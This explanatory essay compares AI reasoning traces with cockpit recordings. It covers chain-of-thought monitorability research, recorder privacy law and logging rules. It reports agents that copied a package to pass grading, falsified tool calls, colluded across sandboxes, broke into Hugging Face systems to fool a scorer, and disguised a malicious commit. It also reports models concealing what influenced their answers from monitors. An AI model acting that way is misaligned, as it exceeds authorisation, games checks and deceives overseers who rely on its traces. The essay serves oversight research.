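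Few traces are fully faithful, but an investigator usually has a narrower question, such as whether an agent knew a feature was still in use when it deleted that feature's test. The trace only has to contain enough to answer that question, and it can be incomplete or even wrong about the rest. This is the main argument for using traces despite the results of hint tests.

### Measuring what a reader can detect

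OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the work of Guan and colleagues, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated, relied on a hint or used a particular theorem. The monitor reads the trace and is usually another language model. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the trace, and a more capable monitor can raise the score of an agent that hasn't changed.

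OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in three groups. Intervention evaluations extend the hint test. Researchers change something in the agent's situation and see whether the monitor can work out why the behaviour changed. For process evaluations, experts list the few possible routes to a solution, such as the theorems that could solve a mathematics problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. Outcome-property evaluations use results that researchers can check independently. For example, if they know which programs game their tests, they can ask the monitor to predict this from the agent's reasoning or actions.

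The main score multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores about 0.25.

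Intervention evaluations need an extra step, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint produced. Researchers can only estimate a minimum:

minimum share due to the hint = (rate with the hint − rate without it) ÷ rate with the hint

If a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint must account for at least 30 of every 50 hinted answers, or 60%. Researchers calculate a monitor's sensitivity by dividing the share of hinted answers it flags by this minimum and capping the result at 1, as with the corrected disclosure rate. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 45% of hinted answers, its sensitivity is 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75.

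The specificity half of the score is less reliable. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that these experiments rarely identify cases where the hint had no influence. A hint for B may still have influenced a model that answers C, so a monitor that reports this influence could lose points for a correct report. They leave specificity out of their own score, but concede that a model could then get a perfect score by citing every detail in the prompt as an influence.

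Other developers have begun to use the measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a new model, Beam, using 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. Like Guan and colleagues, it uses one set of responses to select the cases where an intervention matters and another to score them. Using the same set for both would favour cases where the effect looked large by luck.

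### Traces compared with actions and outputs

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI also let monitors of its o4-mini model reason for longer, and their scores rose faster if they could see the trace. This suggests that traces contain evidence that a quick reading misses.

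Part of the advantage comes from the design of the tests. In a multiple-choice question with a hint, the model's only action is to give a letter, and no monitor could tell from the letter whether the hint mattered. The gap could be smaller for an investigator of a real agent, who may have thousands of tool calls to study. But the design probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because some of OpenAI's tests involve tools and the finding held almost everywhere.

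A good average monitorability score is little help to an investigator who suspects flattery. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is trying to please the user. This fits the hint tests, in which models often failed to mention deferring to somebody. OpenAI also warns that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that each one covers a single aspect of reasoning.

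The score also doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. If an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs and the monitor that scored 0.72 checks them all, it will flag 8 of the cheating runs and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. Misbehaviour is more likely when an investigator is looking into a known incident, but the investigator still has to consider how likely it was before the monitor raised an alarm.

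OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get similar performance, and have an easier model to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can work out more without writing it down. OpenAI calls the extra computation or slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

In the experiments with follow-up questions, monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply than when they also saw the reasoning it wrote before replying. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their traces. This suggests that an investigator who asks an agent why it deleted a file should keep the new trace as well as the answer.

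### When the model needs the written steps

In an August 2025 study of when traces are informative, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. The models could use some of these clues only by writing out their reasoning. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model used one of the clues that required written reasoning, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use, even if the trace was not a faithful account of everything else.

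Emmons and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). They took questions each model could usually answer correctly and added hints pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the letter, while complex ones had to be decoded, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0 and working out (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

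Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that followed the hints generally wrote out how they decoded them.

Part of this drop may have nothing to do with openness, because a model that can't decode a hint, or doesn't try to, won't follow it. Dhoot and Hao say their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They then tried other puzzles and measured how much each model needed its trace to solve them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could decode hints based on multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the others could not. Yet across every combination of model and puzzle, models concealed their use of the hint less than 30% of the time, even where they had no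 need to write. Much of the disclosure was therefore a habit that a developer could train away.

Bürger and colleagues raise the most important objection, which is that a model may need its trace to reach the answer without needing it to take account of the particular detail an investigator cares about. In one of their tests, a model diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 items about each patient, including sex, medication and laboratory results. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so the model could not have been using the trace to justify an answer it already had.

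The researchers then removed one item at a time and sampled at least a thousand new traces. By the minimum-share calculation, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses by Qwen3-8B, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine had influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either item. The researchers used a separate model to judge this and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

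The model may have reasoned about the laboratory results and then adjusted its answer for sex at the last moment. To test this, the team took traces written without the patient's sex and added that detail only when the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, or 14% for the thyroxine entry. The patient's sex had mostly influenced the answer earlier, by steering the written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

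The models were small, with no more than 31 billion parameters, and the details were harmless. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a necessary trace must be complete. It is also worrying for medicine. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. A doctor who read the thyroid traces would see a sensible argument from the laboratory results and no sign that the patient's sex had mattered.

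The two sets of findings are compatible because decoding a hint takes several steps of its own, while a patient's sex can bias many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible once the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, though they have not tested this. If they are right, an investigator can expect a trace to contain an elaborate plan but not everything that made the plan attractive. For example, an agent that must find a hidden file, copy it and disguise the copy will probably write about those steps, but it may not mention that the user's impatience made cheating more likely.

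Many harmful actions need no plan. For example, an agent can delete a file with one short command. The Frontier Model Forum says that reading traces works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss those that do not.

### The value of an admission

Deletions are also often accidents. Willison (2026) quoted a statement by Thibault Sottiaux about reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said that, most commonly, the model was trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by "an honest mistake". The statement does not mention reasoning traces, and an action log would record the same deletion if the model had meant to delete the directory.

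Suppose that, before reading the trace in a case like this, an investigator gives odds of 1 to 4 that the deletion was deliberate, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that traces include a statement of the purpose in 60% of deliberate cases and a similar statement in 2% of accidental ones. These figures are illustrative. The 2% accounts for misleading traces, such as one in which the agent considers deleting the file, decides against it, and then deletes it by mistake.

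Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such a trace if deliberate ÷ chance of such a trace if accidental)

If the purpose appears in the trace, the odds become 1/4 × 0.60/0.02, or 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88%. If it doesn't appear, the odds become 1/4 × 0.40/0.98, or about 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9%.

The same result is easier to see with 1,000 cases, of which 200 would be deliberate and 800 accidental at these odds. The purpose appears in the trace in 120 of the deliberate cases and 16 of the accidental ones, so 120 of those 136 cases, or 88%, are deliberate. It is missing from the trace in 80 deliberate cases and 784 accidental ones, so 80 of those 864 cases, or 9%, are deliberate.

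The table shows what happens when the assumed rates change.

| Purpose stated in deliberate cases | Purpose stated in accidental cases | Probability of a deliberate deletion if stated | Probability of a deliberate deletion if silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |
| 25% | 2% | 76% | 16% |
| 95% | 2% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

An admission can be strong evidence even if most guilty agents' traces lack one. When the statement rate falls from 60% to 25%, an admission still raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 76%. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence. At the 25% rate, it lowers the probability only from 20% to 16%, so an investigator who cleared every agent whose trace lacked an admission would be wrong about one time in six.

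Silence in the trace comes closest to clearing the model in the 95% row. That row might apply to a deletion that took a long plan, which the model could hardly have carried out without writing about it. For a single short command, the 25% row or something worse seems more realistic.

The last row shows that the strength of an admission as evidence depends heavily on how rarely innocent traces contain one. If that rate rises from 2% to 10%, an admission becomes much weaker evidence, while silence tells an investigator about as much as before. Hint tests mostly measure whether a trace mentions an influence, which is different from stating a purpose, so they do not supply this rate. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. That figure is closer to the statement rate an investigator needs, but the calculation also needs the matching figure for honest episodes.

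Repeating a purpose in a trace adds little evidence, because a model that has written something once is likely to write it again. If a trace states the same purpose five times, the investigator cannot multiply the odds by 30 each time. Similarly, the eleven repetitions of "I rely on God" on EgyptAir 990 were not eleven separate pieces of evidence. A trace that states an innocent purpose also differs from one that states no purpose. The value of an innocent statement as evidence depends on how often a model with a worse purpose would write the innocent one instead.

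### Traces in real investigations

Developers have already used traces to explain what agents were trying to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. It obtained the original and copied it into its submission. An investigator could see the copying in the action log, but couldn't tell from the log alone whether the agent had assumed this was allowed. In its trace, the agent asked whether there might be a "grading integrity issue" and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." This is good evidence that the agent wanted a passing result and had noticed a possible objection, but weaker evidence that it knew it was breaking a rule, because it phrased the objection as a question.

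In the larger case in the same document, OpenAI was running agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

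Hugging Face held data related to the benchmark, so the obvious explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. An early outside account, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, gave this as their motive. Ezell and colleagues had warned in 2025 that reports of AI incidents rely largely on public data, which leaves out agents' reasoning.

OpenAI then gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the flag, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method, and they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this effort could not have improved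 their results.

Tool calls alone would not have revealed this false belief, and without it the break-in makes little sense, since the agent already had its answer. However, the agents discussed the scorer in messages to one another, which a full action log would include. The traces added each agent's own reasons for taking part. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

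OpenAI instead named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but it also said that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. With about 700 agents involved, both motives were probably present. The disagreement is mild, but it shows that two teams can read traces from the same incident and describe its purpose differently.

The traces showed more clearly what individual agents knew. One wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. An action log would show a pause, a message and an action, which could just as easily mean the agent had been waiting its turn. Other agents read about the attack, called it unethical in their traces and left. An investigator with only their tool calls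 might not be able to tell refusal from lack of interest.

In some places the trace was more reliable than the action log. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or output was not the real one. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones. In one case, the agent's reasoning described the false output as a successful test. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. When they explained the tampering, they said they aimed to trick the automatic scorer rather than people.

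METR's conclusions about motive still warrant some caution. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not rerun it to test their interpretation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing.

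In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. An analysis agent's account of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent flagged the first account as possibly overstating how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change. METR called the behaviour straightforwardly malicious, but its staff could not read every transcript closely enough to check all such judgements themselves.

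## Who may read the record, and does recording change what is said?

METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI chose to share it. Nobody has that much discretion over a cockpit recording. Pilots don't choose to be recorded, and in return governments restrict who may listen to the recording and how they may use it. The argument for these restrictions is that crews who fear punishment or embarrassment will say less, making the recordings less useful to investigators.

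### What the FAA promised

Pilots and regulators remember this bargain differently. When the FAA first required voice recorders in 1964, some people urged it to forbid every use except accident investigation. The agency replied that it could not bind the courts and promised only to keep recordings out of its own enforcement cases, as a government lawyer recalled at the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004).

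James Johnson, a lawyer for the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, told the same hearing that pilots in 1964 had believed the recordings would be used only for safety. The union said pilots had been told this, according to The Herald, a newspaper in Washington state. Pilots felt betrayed when lawyers began using the recordings to argue about liability. The FAA seems to have kept its promise, but it had promised less than pilots thought.

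The promise is now in the regulations, which bar the FAA from using a cockpit recording to fine a pilot or act against a pilot's licence. Congress has also barred the NTSB, under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, from releasing any of the audio to the public, so the public can't hear the speakers' tone of voice. The agency must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

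In 2004, the NTSB also restricted its own staff's access to recordings. Only four people could hear a recording without special permission, and everyone who listened had to sign a log each time. Representatives of airlines, unions and manufacturers who helped to transcribe a recording signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the agency destroyed their notes before they left.

### Delta 1141 and the courts

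Congress tightened the rules for courts after a news programme played a cockpit recording in 1989. The recording came from Delta flight 1141, which crashed on take-off at Dallas–Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. Delta had the recording after the NTSB finished its investigation, and a Texas court ordered the airline to give it to a local television station.

A law passed in 1990 made such a recording harder to obtain. Under another section of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a judge must first examine the material in private. The judge may release it to a party in a lawsuit only if the published transcript does not give that party enough information for a fair trial and the unpublished material is necessary for a fair trial. The court must then forbid any use outside the case and seal whatever it admits as evidence.

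Johnson, who worked on drafts of the law, had modelled these conditions on the protection of classified information. He hoped that most judges would find them unmet, but he told the hearing that he had been wrong. In his experience, litigants had obtained all or nearly all of the recording in every major accident case. Johnson wanted stronger protection, so he had a reason to stress the failures, but the NTSB's lawyer also said that use in litigation was apparently the norm. The law has done better at keeping recordings off television. Johnson knew of no recording of a domestic accident that had reached the American public since 1990.

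These rules don't cover the airline itself. The FAA has no control over what a recorder's owner does with the audio after the recorder is returned. It advises worried pilots to raise the matter with their employers. An airline that wants to question a pilot about a conversation needs no court order, because it already has the recording. Some union contracts limit such use, according to Johnson. An FAA official at the 2004 hearing mentioned companies that had used recordings for discipline, and the NTSB's lawyer had heard of a few cases.

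### Protection in other countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standard in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs civil aviation. According to ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), from the moment of an accident nobody may use the cockpit recording or its transcript for anything except the investigation, unless an authority chosen by the state decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. The restriction covers the whole recording, whoever holds it, and continues after the final report.

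ICAO calls this decision a balancing test. If prosecutors want a recording that would settle a disputed fact in a serious case, the authority would need a strong reason to refuse. Prosecutors have little claim to a recording that has no bearing on any disputed fact. The authority can also attach conditions, such as a closed hearing. The test does not extend to broadcasting, because Annex 13 prohibits releasing the audio to the public. Investigators may still print relevant parts of the transcript in their report.

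During an investigation, Annex 13 does not give flight data recordings the protection it gives cockpit voice recordings. ICAO worries that crews who distrust the safeguards may become unwilling to talk freely. This worry does not extend to flight data, because a pilot can choose not to speak but still has to fly the aircraft.

ICAO cannot enforce its standards. A presentation on the aviation safety website SKYbrary (2020) put worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings at about 49%. Recordings shared between countries have also become public. The NTSB gave Colombian authorities the tape from an American Airlines crash near Cali, and the American programme *Dateline* later broadcast it. The NTSB's lawyer knew of no US law that this had broken.

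IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cites the Cali recording in arguing that crews should keep a button for erasing the audio. It also complains that airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes. An erase button would protect privacy after an ordinary flight, but after a near miss a crew could use it to erase the evidence before anyone asked for it.

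### The Air India recording

India's investigators have taken the strictest view of these rules. Yadav reports in *Air India crash report likely in Oct* that they told the Supreme Court in July 2026 that they would not release the audio from Air India 171. They cited Rule 17(5) of India's 2025 investigation rules, which they called an "absolute statutory prohibition" on disclosing cockpit audio to the public. According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), they also refused to share the Air India audio with any outside committee, because disclosure could damage this inquiry and future ones.

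Roy reported in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the dead captain's father and a federation of Indian pilots are among those asking the court for an independent inquiry. This secrecy is supposed to protect their interests. Rule 17(5), as the investigators quoted it, covers sound and images, so it would not by itself prevent them from printing a transcript in the final report.

Families of the victims want the original data. Romin Vahora, who lost three relatives, asked about a summarised report, "what guarantee do we have that it is accurate?", according to The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026). He also asked why investigators had published part of the cockpit conversation if they thought it should stay private. Withholding the audio follows the international standard, but his complaint is fair because the investigators had already made an exception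 by paraphrasing one exchange.

### Do recorded pilots say less?

The argument about candour came up again when the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders in December 2023. AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule* reported that the Air Line Pilots Association asked for stronger protection of the recordings, while the Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations opposed the rule altogether. Of the 114 submissions to the FAA, 37 raised privacy, and most of these were about misuse, leaks or discipline. Four individuals and the Teamsters union said in their submissions that crews would talk less openly. They also feared that employers would misunderstand conversations and that accidents could result.

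Three people objected that a longer recording would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. Investigators may have good reason to want that material, as they did with the Germanwings co-pilot's previous flight.

The FAA decided that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns about recordings it held. It gave no evidence for or against self-censorship, and apparently no one else has either. ICAO says only that distrust "may result" in less open communication. Johnson told the 2004 hearing that his union had not polled its members about recording images in the cockpit, although local branches had clearly opposed it.

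A Canadian judge has rejected the argument that releasing a cockpit recording would discourage pilots from speaking freely. After a passenger aircraft hit the ground while landing in a snowstorm, passengers sued the airline and the manufacturer. The manufacturer asked for the cockpit recording, and Canada's accident investigators objected. According to the law firm AHBL's *SCC hears case on production of on board CVR following TSB investigation*, the judge found that a restricted release would have no "chilling effect" on pilots, relying on their professionalism and on the release of recordings in other countries. The important part of the recording also came from a phase of flight in which crews should discuss only operations, so it contained little private conversation.

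The dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). Seven of the nine judges dismissed the investigators' appeal. The other two thought the investigators should have had the chance to argue their case in private, according to a summary by the court's staff. The first judge's finding about candour was a reasonable inference, but it was not a measurement either.

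The closest available figure on whether recording changes what pilots say comes from Plane & Pilot's *Survey Results*, in which nearly 40% of responding readers said FAA enforcement would make them post flight videos far more carefully or not at all. This is weak evidence about cockpit speech because the readers chose whether to respond, and because not publishing a video is much easier than staying silent while working with another pilot.

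Self-censorship would be difficult to measure. A researcher would want to compare what crews say with and without a recorder, but unrecorded conversations leave no audio to study. Comparing airlines with strict and loose protections for recordings would be more practical, but the laws meant to protect candour also keep researchers from hearing most of the audio.

Some indirect evidence suggests that recording does not greatly change what crews say. If Johnson is right, litigants have been obtaining recordings in major cases for decades, and pilots know it. Yet the NTSB still values the recordings for what they reveal about crews' intentions, so crews have evidently not stopped talking altogether. They may still leave out a doubt about a colleague or an admission of tiredness, and an investigator could not detect the omission.

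### Training in place of punishment

Pilots may fear that they will lose their licence over a recording or that their families will hear it on television. The nearest counterpart for a language model is training, because penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can teach it to leave that out. However, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a 2026 study of 13 models, found that the models were poor at deliberately shaping their traces, even when told that somebody was monitoring them.

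OpenAI says it is committed to applying no training pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. This does not rule out indirect effects on the traces from training the models' answers. The commitment is voluntary, and an outsider cannot tell from reading a trace whether OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI also promised to publish how well its new models can control their traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

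With a model, the danger to candour comes mainly from what the developer does with the trace. A judge can read traces without changing what the model writes later, as long as nobody uses the judge's reaction as a training reward. Pilots are different because they learn from what happened to other pilots.

### Who can read a raw trace?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers can read and store its whole trace. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer decides what to show. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and gave users a summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces itself.

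The commercial reason is that a rival could train its own model on the traces. The third reason is closer to the argument for protecting cockpit speech. OpenAI wanted to avoid training the reasoning on company policy or users' preferences, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished text that might result. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then began summarizing longer traces with Claude 4 a few months later. It invited developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

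A business that builds an agent on another company's model may therefore see no more of the model's reasoning than an ordinary user does. Its action log can include every tool call, but the only complete record of the reasoning is on the developer's servers, if the developer kept it. If a shop's purchasing agent orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100, the shop may be legally responsible for the order but would have to ask the developer why the agent placed it. The developer would decide what to disclose, even though it might itself be at fault.

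A summary could omit the sentence that matters even if everyone acted honestly. A system that shortens 5,000 words to 100 tends to keep the main argument and drop a passing doubt, such as the agent's remark in the OpenAI case about a possible "grading integrity issue". Vahora's question about the Air India report applies here too. A reader who has only the summary cannot check it against the original.

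Outside assessors see raw traces when a developer agrees, as OpenAI did for METR, whereas aircraft accident investigators have a legal right to the recorder.

Courts can order a company to produce records it holds. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case. The order covered users' conversations, but a court could in principle order a company to produce stored reasoning too. US law does not give reasoning traces the special protection it gives cockpit recordings. But a company cannot produce a trace that no longer exists, so what a court can obtain depends largely on what companies are required to keep.

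### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three articles on logs, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams. They usually wouldn't cover an agent that writes software or books travel.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
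| 19 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum, and a system's purpose may call for a longer period. Six months is still short compared with the five years that EU investment firms must keep recorded calls and messages. A rejected job applicant might take more than six months to suspect that the system had been unfair.

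The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, these articles did not require a company whose recruitment system went wrong in early 2026 to have logged anything.

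None of the three articles mentions reasoning. Article 12 requires a record of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and let deployers supervise its operation. Someone could argue that a trace qualifies, because a sentence such as "the applicant is probably too old" would help to identify a risk. But a provider could plausibly argue that it had met the duty by recording only inputs, outputs, times and errors.

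The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. These are records of actions and data, much like the fields in an order audit trail, so a company could comply fully without recording why the system did anything.

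The words "under its control" weaken the duty further. If a bank assesses loans with another company's model and receives only summaries of the model's reasoning, the bank never has the raw trace. If the bank built the loan system itself, the model's developer may not count as that system's provider. Both companies could then comply with the Act even if neither kept the trace.

### Candour and responsibility

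Aviation limits the use of cockpit recordings for punishment so that crews will keep speaking freely. ICAO accepts that this can conflict with justice, so it asks for a balancing test. The conflict is milder with AI in one respect, because a model's later traces do not become less revealing when a court holds a company responsible on the basis of an earlier one. There is therefore little reason to withhold traces from courts just to keep later traces revealing.

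The company is more likely to respond as a pilot might. If it keeps losing lawsuits because of its traces, it has a motive to delete them early, show outsiders less, or train the model to write more presentable ones. Johnson's pilots could only talk less, whereas a developer can change both the recording system and the model. A promise not to use traces against developers would remove some of that motive, but it would also deprive injured people of what may be the best evidence about the harm. A duty to keep raw traces for a fixed period, combined with a commitment to leave them out of training rewards, seems better. Investment firms already have to keep recordings of calls, including ones that might incriminate them.

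Privacy is a better reason for restricting access, though the person who needs protection is usually not the one under investigation. A pilot knows about the microphone and is talking about work, but a trace may contain whatever the user typed or the agent found, including facts about people who have never used the system. Suppose an agent that manages an employee's calendar cancels a business trip, and its trace shows that it had read an email about the employee's cancer treatment and thought the trip unwise. An employer who reads the trace to learn why the agent cancelled the trip will also learn about the cancer, which the employee may want to keep private.

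Removing names would not help, since the employer knows whose calendar it was. Removing the mention of the illness would delete the reason for the action, which is the only part the investigator needs. ICAO recognises the same difficulty with aviation records. Where removing identifying details would defeat the purpose of disclosure, it suggests protective orders, closed proceedings, private review by a judge, or summaries.

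These safeguards would suit traces fairly well. An independent reader could read the calendar agent's raw trace and report that the agent had acted on private medical information, not on a colleague's instruction. If the employer disputed this, a court could let the employer's lawyers read the passage but order them not to share it. ICAO also gives some weight to whether people knew, when the record was made, how others might use it. Pilots know roughly who may hear them, but few people who email a friend expect the message to appear in a reasoning trace, so their consent is a poor basis for releasing one.

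## What other evidence can check a reasoning trace?

An investigator who obtains a raw trace still has to decide how much to trust it. Investigators have the same problem with cockpit speech, and since 2000 the NTSB has asked for a third recorder, a camera, to help with it.

### Cameras in the cockpit

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the FAA, listed five investigations hampered by the lack of a view inside the cockpit. One was EgyptAir 990, whose data recorder sampled more than 150 measurements but did not show who moved the controls. In two others, ValuJet 592 and Swissair 111, the crews reported smoke, but investigators could not tell how bad it was or whether the crews' efforts to clear it worked.

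The agency wanted colour images that showed, in darkness as well as sunlight, where everyone in the cockpit was, what they did and how each control was set. The cameras did not have to point at the pilots' faces. The agency also wanted the circuit breakers for all the recorders out of the crew's reach, because of SilkAir 185, a Boeing 737 that crashed in Indonesia in 1997. The voice recorder on that flight stopped almost six minutes before the data recorder, which stopped nearly two minutes before impact. Investigators found no fault that would explain this, and one possibility was that somebody in the cockpit had pulled the breakers.

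The Air Line Pilots Association replied that images are "subject to misinterpretation" and may lead investigators away from the right conclusion. It would rather have more and better flight data. According to The Air Current, the FAA said for years that it had seen no compelling evidence for cameras, then in 2020 began citing privacy and security instead. A 2023 bill in Congress would have required 25 hours of cockpit video on airliners, but the requirement was removed within weeks. For its 2021–22 list of priorities, the NTSB noted that it had been asking for cameras for 20 years and that they were still not required in airliners.

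In 2021 the FAA told FlightGlobal that it was helping to define more limited recorders, which might film only displays or the positions of switches and knobs. Such a camera might show whose hand was on a fuel switch, which is what outsiders most want to know about Air India 171.

Helicopter makers have adopted video faster than airlines, and a crash in Australia was the first real test of what it adds. For more than four decades, Robinson helicopters had occasionally broken up in flight. Head (2025) writes that investigators could usually tell that the rotor hub had struck the mast, but not why. People therefore disagreed about whether to blame the design or the pilots. In October 2023, a Robinson R66 with a camera on board broke up in turbulence near Hawks Nest, New South Wales, killing the pilot, who was alone.

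The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found fault with both the pilot's flying and the helicopter's design. According to its *R66 in-flight break-up highlights the risk of rapid right roll* (2025), the helicopter was flying on autopilot at 115 knots, 45 knots above the maker's recommended maximum for significant turbulence. It broke up 3.5 seconds after the turbulence took the load off its main rotor. The footage shows that the pilot had food in the right hand and so used the left to move the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor. As the helicopter rolled right, the pilot pushed the cyclic left instead of easing it back, which made a rotor strike more likely. The ATSB also found that the helicopter's lopsided tail stabiliser adds significantly to this kind of roll.

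The pilots' union has a point, because anyone who saw only the footage of a pilot eating lunch might have blamed the pilot alone. Investigators avoided that mistake by combining the video with flight data and an analysis of the design. The video still cannot show why the pilot pushed left. It was probably an instinctive attempt to stop the roll, but this is the kind of guess about intent that investigators have always had to make.

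### Matching the trace to inputs and actions

For an AI agent, the nearest thing to a camera is an independent record of everything that goes into the model and everything the agent does. Vispute and Kadam propose three programs that collect such a record without the agent's help, in logs the agent cannot alter. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. Another logs each command the agent gives to the operating system, and the third records when files are created, changed or deleted.

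A separate program then compares the logs with the agent's account and scores the account from 0 to 1. The score drops if the agent left out an action, made one up or misreported the details. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn. The same comparison would probably have exposed the falsified tool calls that METR found in the Hugging Face case.

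Some statements of purpose can also be tested this way. If an agent writes that it will rule out a fault in the network's address system but never checks that system, it did not follow its stated plan. Running the check is only weak evidence of the stated purpose, since the same check might serve some other purpose.

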